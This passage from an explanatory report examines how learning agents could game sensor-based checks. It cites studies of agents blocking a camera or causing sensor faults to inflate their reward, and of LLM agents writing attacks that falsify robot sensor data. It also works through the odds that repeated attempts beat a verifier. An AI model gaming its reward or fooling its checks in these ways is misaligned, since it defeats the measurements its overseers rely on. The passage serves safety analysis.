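*MONA* (2025) has the closest structure. In a toy grid world, an agent earns one point for each block it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent can push a block in front of the camera and then earn more than one point. Like a robot working beside the tank, it can change what a sensor sees and learn from its score. But this camera is simulated and has no physical noise to check.

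*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adds sensor faults to simulated robots. In one case, a legged robot's motion sensor malfunctions when the robot hits the ground hard, and the robot gets extra reward for hard impacts at high speed. It can therefore get more reward by causing the fault than by moving well. Luo and colleagues ran their trained programs on a physical arm, but used no fingerprint check between the camera and the reward.

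The best evidence on how AI agents adapt to a check comes from Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*. Language-model agents wrote programs to attack or defend a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot, and some of the attacks falsified sensor data. After each of eight rounds, the agents received the results and their opponents' code. In the humanoid study, 30 of 40 attacks stopped the undefended robot from completing a short walk. Against those 30, the defended robot completed only 11 of 90 walks. The defender repeatedly tightened its limits on acceptable readings, and some later attacks stayed within the limits then in force.

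These attackers could read the defence's code, which the tank's agent might not be able to do. The rules also barred them from interfering with the independent referee, which judged each walk from the simulator's true state. The tank's agent might not be restricted in this way, and its owner needs a sensor because a tank has no such referee.

The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes a similar weakness in programs that judge robots. Some failure detectors have a statistical guarantee that holds while the robot's control program stays fixed but weakens once the robot trains against the detector. Developers also measure how well their own reward models resist gaming, and they have no shared benchmark for doing so.

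Repetition matters even without learning. If a verifier accepts a forgery with probability *q*, the chance that it accepts at least one of *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000, a forger who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that learns from its successes could do better, because its chance of success on each attempt (*q*) would rise.

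Fear of discovery may not restrain such an agent either. Cankaya's design assumes an adversary who wants to stay hidden, and whom the system deters if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the loss if caught and *G* the gain from cheating. For a state, *L* could be the collapse of a treaty. For an agent in training, it may be no more than a low score on one attempt, followed by another attempt. Published false acceptance rates mostly come from forgeries that did not improve in response to the verifier, so they could be much too low for an agent that does.
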